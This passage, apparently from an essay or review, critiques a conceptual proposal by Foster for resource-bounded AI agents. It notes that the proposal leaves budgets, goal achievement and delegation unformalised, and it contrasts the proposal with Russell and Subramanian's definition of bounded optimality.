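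The proposal leaves most of the mathematics undefined. Foster describes an agent by its goal, its method of generating plans, its memory, and the actions and observations available to it, but leaves out the resource limits it is supposed to work within. Foster presents the proposal as a conceptual outline and leaves a formal model of how plans, budgets and constraints interact to future work. The proposal doesn't specify when an agent has achieved a goal, how to combine limits on money, time and risk, or how an agent should divide its budget when it delegates part of a task. As a result, there is no optimality claim to prove yet, and designers have to set budgets by judgement and testing.

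Russell and Subramanian's definition would fill some of these gaps, but it requires the designer to specify the task environment in advance. Foster's agents receive their goals after deployment, often in ordinary language and with important details missing. To define the best program for such an agent, the designer would need to know how likely users are to set each goal and how much they would value each result.
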